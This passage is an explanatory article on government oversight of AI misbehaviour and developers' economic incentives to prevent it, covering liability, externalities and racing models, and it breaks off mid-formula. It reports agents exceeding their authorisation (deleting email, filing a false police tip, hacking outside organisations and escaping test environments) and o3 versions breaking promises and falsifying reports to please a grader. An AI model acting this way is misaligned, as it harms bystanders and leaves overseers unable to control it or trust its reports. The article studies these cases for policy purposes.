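# Government oversight of AI systems and developers' incentives to prevent misbehaviour

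## What AI misbehaviour is and who could prevent it

Government oversight of AI is the work public bodies do to find out how AI systems behave and to intervene when they cause or threaten harm. Part of that work concerns misbehaviour, which occurs when an AI system acts against what its developers and users intended. Nobody asked for the harm, so there may be no wrongdoer to arrest, but the company that trained the system could often have prevented it by spending more time and money. Whether companies will do so unprompted has become a pressing question for lawmakers because many AI systems now run as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent's mistakes take effect before anyone has read them.

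### Misbehaviour, misuse and ordinary error

AI misbehaviour can affect even experts doing everyday tasks. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave an open-source agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She told it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that the agent began deleting messages, and that Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. The same set-up had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the software seems to have lost her instruction to wait for approval when it compressed the mail to fit the model's working memory.

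A more serious case involved people who had no dealings with an AI company. On 18 July 2026, the developer Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and performed sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form, claiming that it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never forwarded to the police, who did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October.

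An AI model can misbehave without breaking an explicit instruction, because misbehaviour is defined by what people intended, including what they did not think to forbid. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". One could blame the instructions rather than the model, but nobody at Anthropic wanted to send invented evidence to a murder inquiry. The dispute matters less to an official than it may seem, since the same company wrote the instructions and trained the model.

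The definition also does not require a motive, so an official can record what a system did and what people had asked of it without settling what, if anything, it wanted. Researchers use "misalignment" for a model's tendency to act in ways that conflict with human intentions. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a narrower class of cases in which a model pursues a motivation of its own against a user's instructions, for example by altering records or hiding a code change. Such cases are misbehaviour, and so is what happened to Yue's inbox, which a lost instruction fully explains.

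In misuse, by contrast, a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. The everyday form is fraud, such as when a criminal has a chatbot write a scam message. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes more serious cases, in which people abused its Claude models in cyber operations between December 2025 and August 2026. In both examples the system does what its user wants, and the police can look for the person responsible.

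Ordinary error is harder to separate from misbehaviour, because nobody intends either one. The useful test is whether the system did its assigned job badly or did something outside it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, gives a minor example of error in which a system cited a nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved passengers. It also gives a grave one, a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. In both cases, the systems answered the question they were asked, but wrongly. The report groups error and misalignment together under "malfunctions", and some cases, including Yue's, are borderline.

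The distinction between fabricating answers and overstepping instructions still matters, because one problem may decline without the other. Fabricated answers have become less common as models have improved. Overstepping looks more persistent in the one large measurement of it, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026). They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. Each task had a written statement of the job and of the actions that fell outside it. They ran every task on four models, in three software set-ups, at two levels of reasoning effort. Across 6,864 runs, agents took at least one unauthorised action 19.2% of the time, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and set-up. More reasoning effort made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high).

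The headline figure shows that overstepping is common under pressure across current models, but it does not give the rate in an ordinary office. The tasks are based on cases where something had already gone wrong, and the researchers built a source of pressure into them. SmarterArticles therefore overstates the result when it takes the figure to mean that an assistant oversteps roughly one time in five. Overstepping does not require an attacker, and agents did it more often under everyday pressures (23.5%) than when an attacker had planted malicious instructions in their path (17.6%).

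### From training to use

Where someone could catch misbehaviour depends on how a company makes a model. The company that trains the model is its developer. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the best models.

The developer begins by collecting a huge amount of text, images and other material and filtering out what it does not want. Filtering can keep dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, out of a model, which helps mainly against misuse.

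The next stage is pre-training, in which the developer feeds the material through a neural network, a large web of adjustable numbers called weights. An algorithm changes the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers do not write the resulting behaviour as rules, so even the developer often cannot explain why a model produced a given output.

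In post-training the developer shapes this raw model into a useful one, largely by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. This can introduce misbehaviour because the reward only approximates what the developer wants. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A developer that looks for such faults during training can still change the reward or the training examples.

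The developer then tests the model. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and it offers the most obvious chance to catch misbehaviour before the public encounters it. Evaluations have two weaknesses that matter for any government oversight that relies on them. Models can increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so good conduct in the test may not carry over. A test can also do damage if the model has a live connection to the outside world, as shown by the false murder tip and the 2026 incidents in which models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* quotes Anthropic's defence that it tests before release because it does not yet know what a model can do. That is a fair reason to test, and also a reason for governments to take an interest in models that no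 customer has yet used.

On its own, a model only produces outputs. To make an agent, a company wraps the model in software. The user states a goal, the model proposes a step, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next step. Because every action passes through this software, the company can use it to withhold a tool, keep a log, or require a person's approval before anything irreversible happens. Zhang and colleagues left such controls out to see what agents would do without them. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. This is a correlation. Agents that keep asking for permission also save their users less work.

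At the release stage, a developer can choose to keep a model for its own staff, offer it over the internet, or publish the weights for anyone to download. If it publishes the weights, it cannot recall the model later, and other people can more easily remove the safeguards.

After release, the developer and the companies that run the model can still monitor it by reading logs and collecting complaints, and they can retrain it. Some misbehaviour appears only at this stage, because users' permissions outlast their purpose. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of the ways agents fail the people they act for, calls this "overextension of delegated authority". Its remedy is letting permissions expire or reviewing them when the work changes. How quickly monitoring catches a problem also depends on how soon someone looks. More than eleven weeks passed between the false tip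 and Anthropic's call to the Philadelphia police.

### Who could act, and who pays

The developer has the most control over the model's behaviour. It chooses the training data, rewards, tests and release date, and any fault it leaves in the model passes to every product that uses the model. Companies that build a model into their own products, such as an airline with a customer-service chatbot, cannot retrain it as thoroughly, but they decide which tools it can use and which actions need approval. Customers write the instructions and may notice when something goes wrong with, for example, their own email.

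Bystanders have no control over an AI system. The Philadelphia detectives and the families of murder victims, for example, had no contract with Anthropic, no account to cancel and no log to read. Harm to people who are neither the developer nor its customers is external harm, which economists call a negative externality. It matters to officials because it does not appear in the company's accounts unless something puts it there.

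Liability, or legal responsibility for harm, is one thing that can. It usually means a duty to pay compensation. Ordinary law on injury, contract and crime already applies to AI companies, but Bengio and colleagues think it is unclear how well that law will work, because harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice and several parties share responsibility. Yue would have faced this difficulty if she had lost something valuable from her inbox. She could have blamed the programmers who wrote the agent's software, the developer of the model inside it, or herself for connecting it to her real email.

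Other parties are not part of the transaction. Testing bodies examine models. Some are private and others are run by governments, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Regulators apply rules to companies and can usually penalise those that break them. Legislatures pass the laws that give regulators their powers, approve funding, and can question companies directly.

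### Overseeing and regulating

Regulating means setting rules, while overseeing means finding out what is happening and being able to act on it. Governments often do both, but they can do either alone. A legislature can forbid AI systems to file false police reports without having any way to learn that one has done so. It can also investigate a matter on which it has made no rule. After the break-ins, an oversight letter on the website of the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic to publish its logs and to say by 24 August 2026 when each test had begun and when the company had learned of each incident. The letter set no standard for future tests. It was also a request, and it relied on the company to supply the information.

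Such lawmakers need oversight capacity, meaning the staff, money, access and legal powers that let a government find out what AI systems do and act on it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar term to the research process inside AI companies. In the paper's account, oversight requires both understanding and informed control, and an organisation with the capacity for oversight may still forgo it out of negligence or to save money. A government may likewise leave its capacity unused, for example by hiring experts and never deploying them.

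Evaluations show how a model behaved under test, but not whether the company ran every test it promised, or whether a manager overruled staff who objected to the result. To find that out, an official needs an audit, which is an outside check of a company's practices and records against a stated standard. Bengio and colleagues also count internal reviews as audits. Brundage and colleagues insist on outsiders with deep access to non-public information, because they think companies should not assess themselves. Their definition is more useful to a government deciding whether to believe a company. Brundage and colleagues add that auditing cannot replace regulation, because an auditor needs a meaningful standard to check against and the company needs a strong reason to meet it.

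Government oversight costs public money and slows companies down, so it makes sense for an official to ask first whether a single company gains enough from preventing misbehaviour to do so by itself. If it does, oversight could be unnecessary, though competition might still weaken that incentive, since a careful company can lose customers to a hasty one. The official can then check this reasoning against the companies' record, and has to decide what companies must disclose only if that record falls short. Disclosures are of little use unless people in government can understand them. Those people also need ways to test models and inspect companies, and their findings need to have consequences. Resistance from companies and hesitation among governments come last, because nobody can judge an objection to oversight before knowing what the oversight would involve.

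## Whether one company gains enough from preventing it

A developer loses something whenever its own model misbehaves, and if the loss is big enough, it will pay for prevention out of self-interest. Racing between companies can change whether prevention is worth paying for, so the argument is easiest to judge for one company considered alone.

### The shared-interest argument

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) names the market, liability law and regulation as three sources of a company's incentive to make safe products. Buyers who know that a product is dangerous pay less for it or buy something else, and a company with a reputation for accidents loses future sales. Liability law makes the company compensate people it has injured. Regulators can fine it, and a scandal may bring stricter rules. Askell and colleagues, who all worked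 at OpenAI at the time, accept the standard economic result that a company will spend as much on safety as society would want if markets work well and buyers and sellers both know the expected harm.

This reasoning applies fairly well to misbehaviour, because the customer is often the first person harmed. An agent that deletes its user's email is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and a developer that fixes the fault has a better product to sell. Businesses seem willing to pay for the improvement. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's safety-first positioning has assured corporate buyers that its models are less risky than those of competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a conference in Washington that he sees no conflict between making models safe and having the best one, according to CIO Dive.

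Scandals also cost companies money. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI admitted that models it was evaluating had hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology. Fatimah (2026) reported the admission to an international audience the next day under the headline *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Companies want to avoid such headlines, especially if they sell agents to businesses.

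The courts have also become more of a threat to AI developers. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that Florida had sued OpenAI, that the chatbot company Character.AI had settled claims against it, and that courts had refused to let chatbot makers rely on Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. On 14 October, eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is that the company claimed without basis that harmful products were safe. Most of the examples concern users, especially children, but the suits also cite the Hugging Face break-in as evidence about "rogue" agents, and Iowa has added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

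Finally, a catastrophe would harm developers too. If a misbehaving system shut down a national power grid, the company's executives would lose power along with everyone else. One can therefore argue that a rational, well-informed developer has no reason to run a large risk for profit. Many people at AI companies also care about how their products affect others. Askell and colleagues therefore describe the purely profit-seeking company as an implausible worst case, and they warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can make them behave that way.

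### When customers compete on safety

Most developers sell to businesses as well as to the public, and competition among those businesses can strengthen the market incentive to prevent misbehaviour. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines this with a mathematical model of one developer and several rival firms that use its AI. One of its examples is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

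In Tsoy's model, the developer first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then bargains with the developer over a fee, decides how much further safety training to pay for, and chooses how much to sell. Accidents cost the firms money through lost reputation or penalties. More training data makes accidents rarer, though with diminishing returns. A firm's cost per sale is *a* + *b*/*n*^β, where *n* is the effective amount of safety data, *b* sets how much accidents cost, and β sets how quickly extra data reduces accidents.

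Tsoy finds that competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals. The firm gains from those sales, but the industry as a whole does not, because its other firms lose them. For example, if five firms sell products that are halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas imply that a given cut in one firm's costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that firm as to the industry.

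Tsoy also compares the firms' spending with the amount that would maximize the sum of the industry's profits and consumers' gains from buying the product. Firms spend more than this amount too if there are enough of them and their products are similar enough. On Tsoy's similarity scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), three firms are enough when products are at 0.8, but it takes eight at 0.5. Adding competitors does not always make products safer, however, because it also reduces profits, and total spending on safety can fall.

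A developer may spend less on safety training than the industry as a whole would like, even though its customers would collectively be willing to pay for more. The training benefits every customer at once, so the developer has more reason to invest as it gains customers. But it recovers the value only through fees, and customers keep part of that value when they negotiate the fees. The shortfall matters because the developer has the most control over how the model behaves.

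Tsoy's result is good evidence for the shared-interest argument when everyday faults cost a paying customer money, but it covers little else. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, assumes in the main analysis that only customers bear the cost of accidents, and uses a measure of welfare that does not directly count harm to consumers, let alone bystanders. A travel agency, for example, will press its supplier about bad advice on cancellations but has much less reason to ask whether the same model might send false evidence to the police.

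### Losses that do not reach the company

Misbehaviour often harms people who are not the company's customers. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 Volkswagen recall over a brake fault that could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the car. Car buyers at least have a personal interest in working brakes. When the victims are outsiders, like the Philadelphia police, the company faces only bad publicity unless the victims can sue or a regulator acts for them.

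Even paying customers cannot easily reward safety they cannot see. Askell and colleagues compare AI models to aviation software, which passengers cannot evaluate for themselves. The opacity of neural networks makes AI models even harder to evaluate. A corporate buyer mostly sees a company's reputation for safety, which the company can sometimes build more cheaply than it can build safe models. The state attorneys general accuse OpenAI of building its reputation this way, by putting up a façade of safety. They have yet to prove it, but a parent who read the company's assurances had no way to check them.

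Buyers could learn about frequent, minor faults by waiting to see which models cause accidents. But waiting is a poor way to learn about a fault that might shut down a hospital network, because buyers would discover it only when it caused the damage.

The developer may not know either. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI released a technical report describing what had happened before the Hugging Face break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to avoid the breach and better access to the evidence than anyone else. Its failure shows that self-interest does not lead a company to prevent a danger it has not noticed or has underestimated.

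A company also avoids the consequences of some harm because nobody can trace the harm to it. If AI systems gradually make people distrust everything they read online, no single developer will have caused the loss, and no victim could say how much each developer owes. Individual deaths are easier to connect to a product, but the law on them is unsettled. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes families who, on 1 December 2026, still didn't know whether a frontier developer can be held legally responsible. One father in that dispute can point to particular words in his son's conversations with ChatGPT, whereas someone whose records an agent had corrupted might not even know that an AI system was involved.

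### The sums for an invented company

An invented example shows how much these gaps can matter. Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance of an accident that would do $50bn of damage, and safeguards costing $200m would cut that chance to 1%. The company would bear $5bn of the loss, including compensation, fines and lost sales, and other people would bear the remaining $45bn.

The safeguards cost $200m and cut the chance of a $50bn loss by one percentage point. That cut is worth $500m to society on average, $300m more than the safeguards cost, so society should want them. But the company itself would lose only $5bn, which makes the same cut worth $50m to it, so it declines to buy them.

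Nobody in this story is malicious or misinformed. The company knows the odds, and it would prefer that the accident did not happen. It simply bears too little of the loss. The general rule is that a company buys a safeguard when

share of the loss it bears × cut in probability × total loss > cost of the safeguard.

With the numbers above, the share would have to reach 40% before the company broke even.

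| Share of the loss that the company bears | Average saving to the company | Result after paying for the safeguards |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% ($5bn) | $50m | $150m worse off |
| 40% ($20bn) | $200m | breaks even |
| 100% ($50bn) | $500m | $300m better off |

The example also shows why a company can sincerely spend money on safety and still spend too little. Even at a 10% share, this developer would pay $30m for a safeguard that had the same effect, and it could truthfully advertise the purchase. But it would refuse a safeguard costing between $50m and $500m, even though society would want it. An official who sees a developer buying some protection can therefore conclude only that the cheap safeguards are in place.

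The share of the losses that the company bears varies by accident. It may be close to 100% when a fault only drives away paying customers, and close to zero when it hurts strangers who never learn the cause. Some companies may also spend more on prevention than their own expected losses justify, because their managers are cautious or decent, or fear a scandal more than its likely financial effect warrants, but an official cannot easily verify these motives in advance.

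### Damages larger than the company

Courts could raise the company's share by making it pay for all the harm it causes. That would work for the $50bn accident if the company could afford the bill, but not for a much larger one, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Askell and colleagues note that if a company's ability to pay limits what a catastrophe can cost it, the company may give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

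Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company is worth $800bn and its model causes a $5tn loss. Even if a court awarded the company's full value to the victims, they would recover at most 16% of their loss. They would probably recover less, since a company that had just caused such a disaster would no longer be worth $800bn. Its shareholders would lose their investment, but they would lose no more if the damage were twice as great.

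Even with this limit, the company would still buy some safeguards. If $200m of safeguards cut the chance of the $5tn disaster by one percentage point, the company would save up to $8bn on average and would buy them. The limit matters more when the disaster is very unlikely or the safeguards are very expensive. Suppose the same $200m cut the chance by only one in ten thousand. Society would still gain $500m, as in the earlier example, but the company would gain at most $80m and would decline. Strict courts can therefore work well for accidents that a company could survive, but they work poorly when the accident is rare and would destroy the company.

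### How much a developer tests

This section has so far assumed that the company knows the odds. In reality it has to decide whether to find them out, and that decision depends on the same incentives. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models a developer that chooses how novel to make an AI product. A more novel product can be more useful, but its side effects on the public are harder to predict. The developer can release the product to everyone at once or first test it on a small group to learn its side effects. In the model, the only drawback of testing for the developer is that it delays sales.

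In the model, the developer suffers from the side effects as any household does, and it charges a price that captures all the benefit to users. It therefore weighs the whole benefit of the product against one household's share of the harm, while society has to weigh the same benefit against the harm to everyone.

These calculations can give very different results. Suppose an economy consists of 99 households and one developer, whose product is worth $100m in total. Society would want the product tested before a general release once the expected harm passed $1m for each of the 100 parties. The developer would skip the test until the expected harm to itself passed $100m.

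Society and the developer would both release a familiar product without testing it if it had little chance of causing harm, and both would test a product that looked dangerous enough to hurt the developer badly. Between these extremes, the developer releases the product untested when society would want a test. Once the harm is known, they also disagree over a middle range of cases, in which the developer keeps selling a product that society would want withdrawn.

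Guerreiro and colleagues show that, in this model, a more cautious approach does not always mean less innovation. Society may prefer a more novel product than the developer would choose, because someone who tests properly and withdraws bad products can risk trying bolder ones.

The model then makes the developer legally responsible for the harm to others. If the developer has to pay in full, it makes the choices that society would want. If its payment cannot exceed its revenue, it still withdraws harmful products once it knows about the harm, since it would earn nothing by selling them. However, it chooses too much novelty and tests too little beforehand, because it ignores any loss beyond what it would have to pay. Requiring tests as well as compensation comes close to the best outcome in the model, although a test is wasteful when a product is safe enough to release immediately.

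The model assumes a single developer with no rivals and a small test that reveals all the side effects perfectly. It also leaves out bad publicity, which would give a real developer another reason to test. The size of the gap in the model therefore doesn't indicate its size in the real world. The direction of the gap is more reliable, because it follows from the developer making the decision while other people bear most of the harm.

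### Sharing in a catastrophe

Guerreiro and colleagues describe a developer who would suffer from a catastrophe along with everyone else and still takes too much risk. This undermines the claim that sharing in the harm is enough to deter developers. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives the example of a person deciding whether to deploy the largest AI model yet. This person thinks there is a 1% chance that the model threatens humanity, and values humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their own career. To them, a 1% risk to that future is therefore less bad than losing a tenth of their career. Calling off the project would damage their career by much more than a tenth, so they go ahead.

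This reasoning does not require anyone to be unusually selfish. In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an economist recalls asking students to imagine cutting off a fingertip while watching news of an earthquake that has killed 100,000 people abroad. The students admit that if their mother asked why they were upset, they would mention the finger. People care about distant disasters, but usually not in proportion to their size.

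The economist argues that a worker at an AI company may see little point in quitting over the danger, since someone else would take the job. A reader makes a good objection in a comment below the essay. A chief executive controls the company's spending, so why would one who values survival and thinks the danger is close keep spending money on more powerful models?

An executive who really believed that disaster was likely and near might well stop, because they would share the danger. If the person in AI Impacts' example put the chance of disaster at 50%, the risk could outweigh several careers, and going ahead would make no sense. Shared danger restrains people much less when they put the risk at 1%, expect the harm decades from now, or think that a rival would build the same system anyway. Officials cannot count on executives to believe that disaster is likely and near, especially when the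 executives' income depends on seeing the risk as small, distant or unavoidable.

### Training a model to please its grader

A company trying to prevent misbehaviour also needs to know whether its efforts have worked, and the usual way of training models makes this difficult. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, an automated grader scores the model's attempts at a task. A model can earn a high score by doing what the developer wanted, or by learning what the grader checks for and producing that. When the grader checks for the right things, both methods produce the same output, so the developer cannot tell which one the model used.

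*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. Researchers from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

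Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It could keep the promise or break it to complete the task. For a version from late in training, the copy whose documents said the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy whose documents said the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader, and the leaders' wishes did little to restrain it. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

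Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of the model increasingly followed the style attributed to the grader over those attributed to users, OpenAI's leaders or European law. When the documents attributed conflicting styles to two of these other parties, the results changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that training made the model give more weight to the grader in particular, rather than making it more obedient in general.

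The results are limited because the versions of o3 had received no safety training, so they were not the product that OpenAI sold. The trend was also clear on only two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the other two, and the researchers do not know why. Still, the study establishes that ordinary training for ability can push a model towards pleasing its grader, and that good scores alone will not reveal this.

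Even if a company shares the public's interest in preventing misbehaviour, it may pay for prevention and get only the appearance of it. If it notices misbehaviour and trains against it, the model may learn what the grader rewards in that setting without changing how it acts elsewhere. Customers usually see the scores but not the reasons behind them, so they cannot correct the mistake either.

A fine does nothing for a company that has no idea what it is doing wrong, while research might help. But part of that ignorance comes from the company bearing only some of the harm, because a company can choose how hard to look. Telling a well-behaved model from one that pleases its grader takes extra work, and Højmark and colleagues needed 36 separately trained copies of each version for the coding-style experiment alone. A company that bears a tenth of the harm has about a tenth of the financial reason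 to pay for such work.

### The comparison with other industries

A defender of the companies can reply that the same is true of other technologies. Cars kill pedestrians, factories pollute rivers, and patients cannot judge the chemistry of their pills. Few people think every industry with side effects needs its own government inspectors, and AI also benefits many people who never pay for it.

The reply is partly right. External harm is common, and Askell and colleagues agree that AI companies have the same kinds of incentive as other companies. They judged in 2019 that these incentives appeared weaker in AI, partly because few rules applied specifically to it and nobody was sure how existing law would apply. The threat from the courts has grown since then, including for OpenAI. The benefits to outsiders are also real and may justify wanting more AI, but they are a poor reason to skip a safeguard.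 In the invented example, spending $200m to save society $500m is still worthwhile however useful the product is.

Drug companies, like AI companies, gain from reaching the market first, yet they do not usually compete by abandoning safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, industry standards, liability and market pressure together make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. A drug company has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell a new medicine. If AI is like medicine, the similarity supports outside oversight but does not show that AI companies would prevent enough harm without it.

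Buyers and courts may also find it harder to push AI developers than other manufacturers to prevent faults. An engineer can usually find and explain a brake fault, but a model's faults are more obscure, and they spread to every product built on it.

Regulators face difficulties too. Askell and colleagues warn that bad rules can discourage innovation and even increase risks to the public. They also say that officials need to understand the technology in detail to write good rules, and that AI companies can move abroad relatively easily.

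## How competition changes the calculation

A developer that would pay to prevent misbehaviour if it had no competitors may stop doing so when it has them, because they can get ahead while it tests and repairs its models. Competition among developers can make everyday faults more common, although Tsoy found that competition among the businesses that buy AI can make them rarer.

### Two companies and one market

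Suppose two developers expect $100bn of profits from the next generation of models. Each can be careful or rush. If they move at the same speed, they split the profits equally, and if only one rushes, it takes 80%. Each company that rushes also creates a 20% chance of a disaster that wipes out both companies' profits. With these invented figures, the companies earn the following amounts on average (A's profits come first):

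| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---:|---:|
| **A is careful** | $50bn, $50bn | $16bn, $64bn |
| **A rushes** | $64bn, $16bn | $32bn, $32bn |

If B is careful, A earns $50bn by being careful too and $64bn by rushing. If B rushes, A earns $16bn by being careful and $32bn by rushing. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. If both rush, they earn $32bn each and face a 36% chance of disaster, when they could have earned $50bn each by being careful. An executive at either company could therefore sincerely call for both to slow down while their own company keeps rushing.

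Economists call this a collective action problem. Askell and colleagues point out that such problems can be good for the public. In a price war, for example, companies hurt one another, but customers pay less. A race that leads developers to cut prevention is different because much of the harm falls on outsiders, whose losses are not in the table.

The outcome depends on how dangerous rushing is. If each company that rushed created a 40% chance of disaster, A would earn only $48bn by rushing while B was careful, so it would rather be careful too. But if B rushed, A would still do better by rushing ($18bn against $12bn). A would therefore be careful only if it was more than 75% sure that B would be. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, challenges the common assumption that the race works like the first version of the game, and lets readers enter their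 own estimates of the danger. The estimate matters because a promise from B, which is useless to A in the first version, could be enough to make A careful in the second.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues give a general rule for when a company should be careful. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to its rival being careful. Let *a* be its payoff if both are careful, *b* if it is careful alone, *c* if it rushes alone, and *d* if both rush. It should be careful when

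*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Each of their five conditions for cooperation changes one of these terms. Trust raises *p*, and shared gains from caution raise *a*. Low exposure raises *b* because a company loses little by being careful alone. Low advantage lowers *c* because a company gains little by exploiting a careful rival. Shared losses from a reckless race lower *d*. Cooperation here only means keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, and the companies can still compete over everything else.

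Executives' statements suggest that they see shared gains. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers agree on limits to AI's abilities, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Such statements are easy to make, but they are also what one would expect from companies that prefer $50bn to $32bn.

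AI companies would share the losses from a catastrophe, and OpenAI has called racing at all costs absurd given the stakes (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). But most misbehaviour causes losses that rivals do not share. When one company's model sends the police a false tip, for example, its rivals lose nothing and may gain a customer.

Trust is weaker, mainly because the companies cannot check on one another. Amodei added in January that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, which the world lacks. Askell and colleagues note that both trust and distrust can reinforce themselves. Companies have a reason to hold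 back when they see a competitor doing so, but they have a reason to stop holding back if they discover that one has been secretly racing ahead.

AI companies are significantly exposed to competition. The July statement describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that a company that falls behind may lose its market permanently, and that one that cannot raise money for computing power risks becoming obsolete. It cites OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a public benefit corporation, which removed limits on its fundraising.

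There is also little sign of low advantage, where a company would gain little by cutting corners. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that catastrophes are so rare and uncertain that working to prevent them gives a company no reliable commercial edge, so a company that skips the work loses little. Askell and colleagues expect a company to gain more from cutting corners when its rivals are near enough to overtake.

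Companies in 2026 therefore have reasons to want an agreement but no safe way to begin one. A government could change the payoffs directly. In the first version of the game, a $20bn penalty for rushing would make caution the better choice for A whatever B did. If B was careful, A would get $50bn by being careful and $44bn by rushing. If B rushed, A would get $16bn by being careful and $12bn by rushing.

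### Gan's model of the race

A two-by-two table cannot show how much faster companies move because of their rivals. Gan (2026) tries to estimate this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using a model of three developers passing through a "takeoff period". This period begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

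Each company divides its computing power between serving customers, making its models more capable, and safety research. At full speed, 45% goes to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety. Gan fixes the safety share and lets each company choose one capability research share for the whole period. The rest goes to customers.

Computing power doubles every six months regardless of what the companies choose, and better models make research ten times as productive by the end of the period. Computing power has diminishing returns, since four times as much only doubles the pace of research. A company that cuts its research share from 50% to 25% therefore finishes in about 22 months instead of 18.

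The danger builds up month by month. Gan's hazard rate is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet, and it has this form:

hazard = (danger of having the current model + danger of each step up × speed of progress) × *e*^(−safety knowledge).

Safety knowledge grows with time, and a year of growth at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A company that delays is therefore better prepared when it reaches each level of capability, but it spends more months exposed to the danger at that level. Over a full-speed takeoff, the hazard adds up to 1.39, so the chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−1.39), or 75%. Three-quarters of the hazard comes in roughly the last three months.

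At the end, one company wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. A company that arrives a year before two rivals who tie has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three arrive together. A catastrophe at any of the companies destroys the value of all three.

Speeding up is bad for the group but looks sensible to the company doing it, because that company counts only its own third of the expected loss from the extra danger. It also counts its better odds of winning the prize as a gain, although its rivals' combined odds fall by the same amount.

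Gan measures the effect by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a company will accept it. With *N* companies, a monthly discount rate *r*, a prize share π, and κ for how strongly an early arrival improves the odds, the answer is

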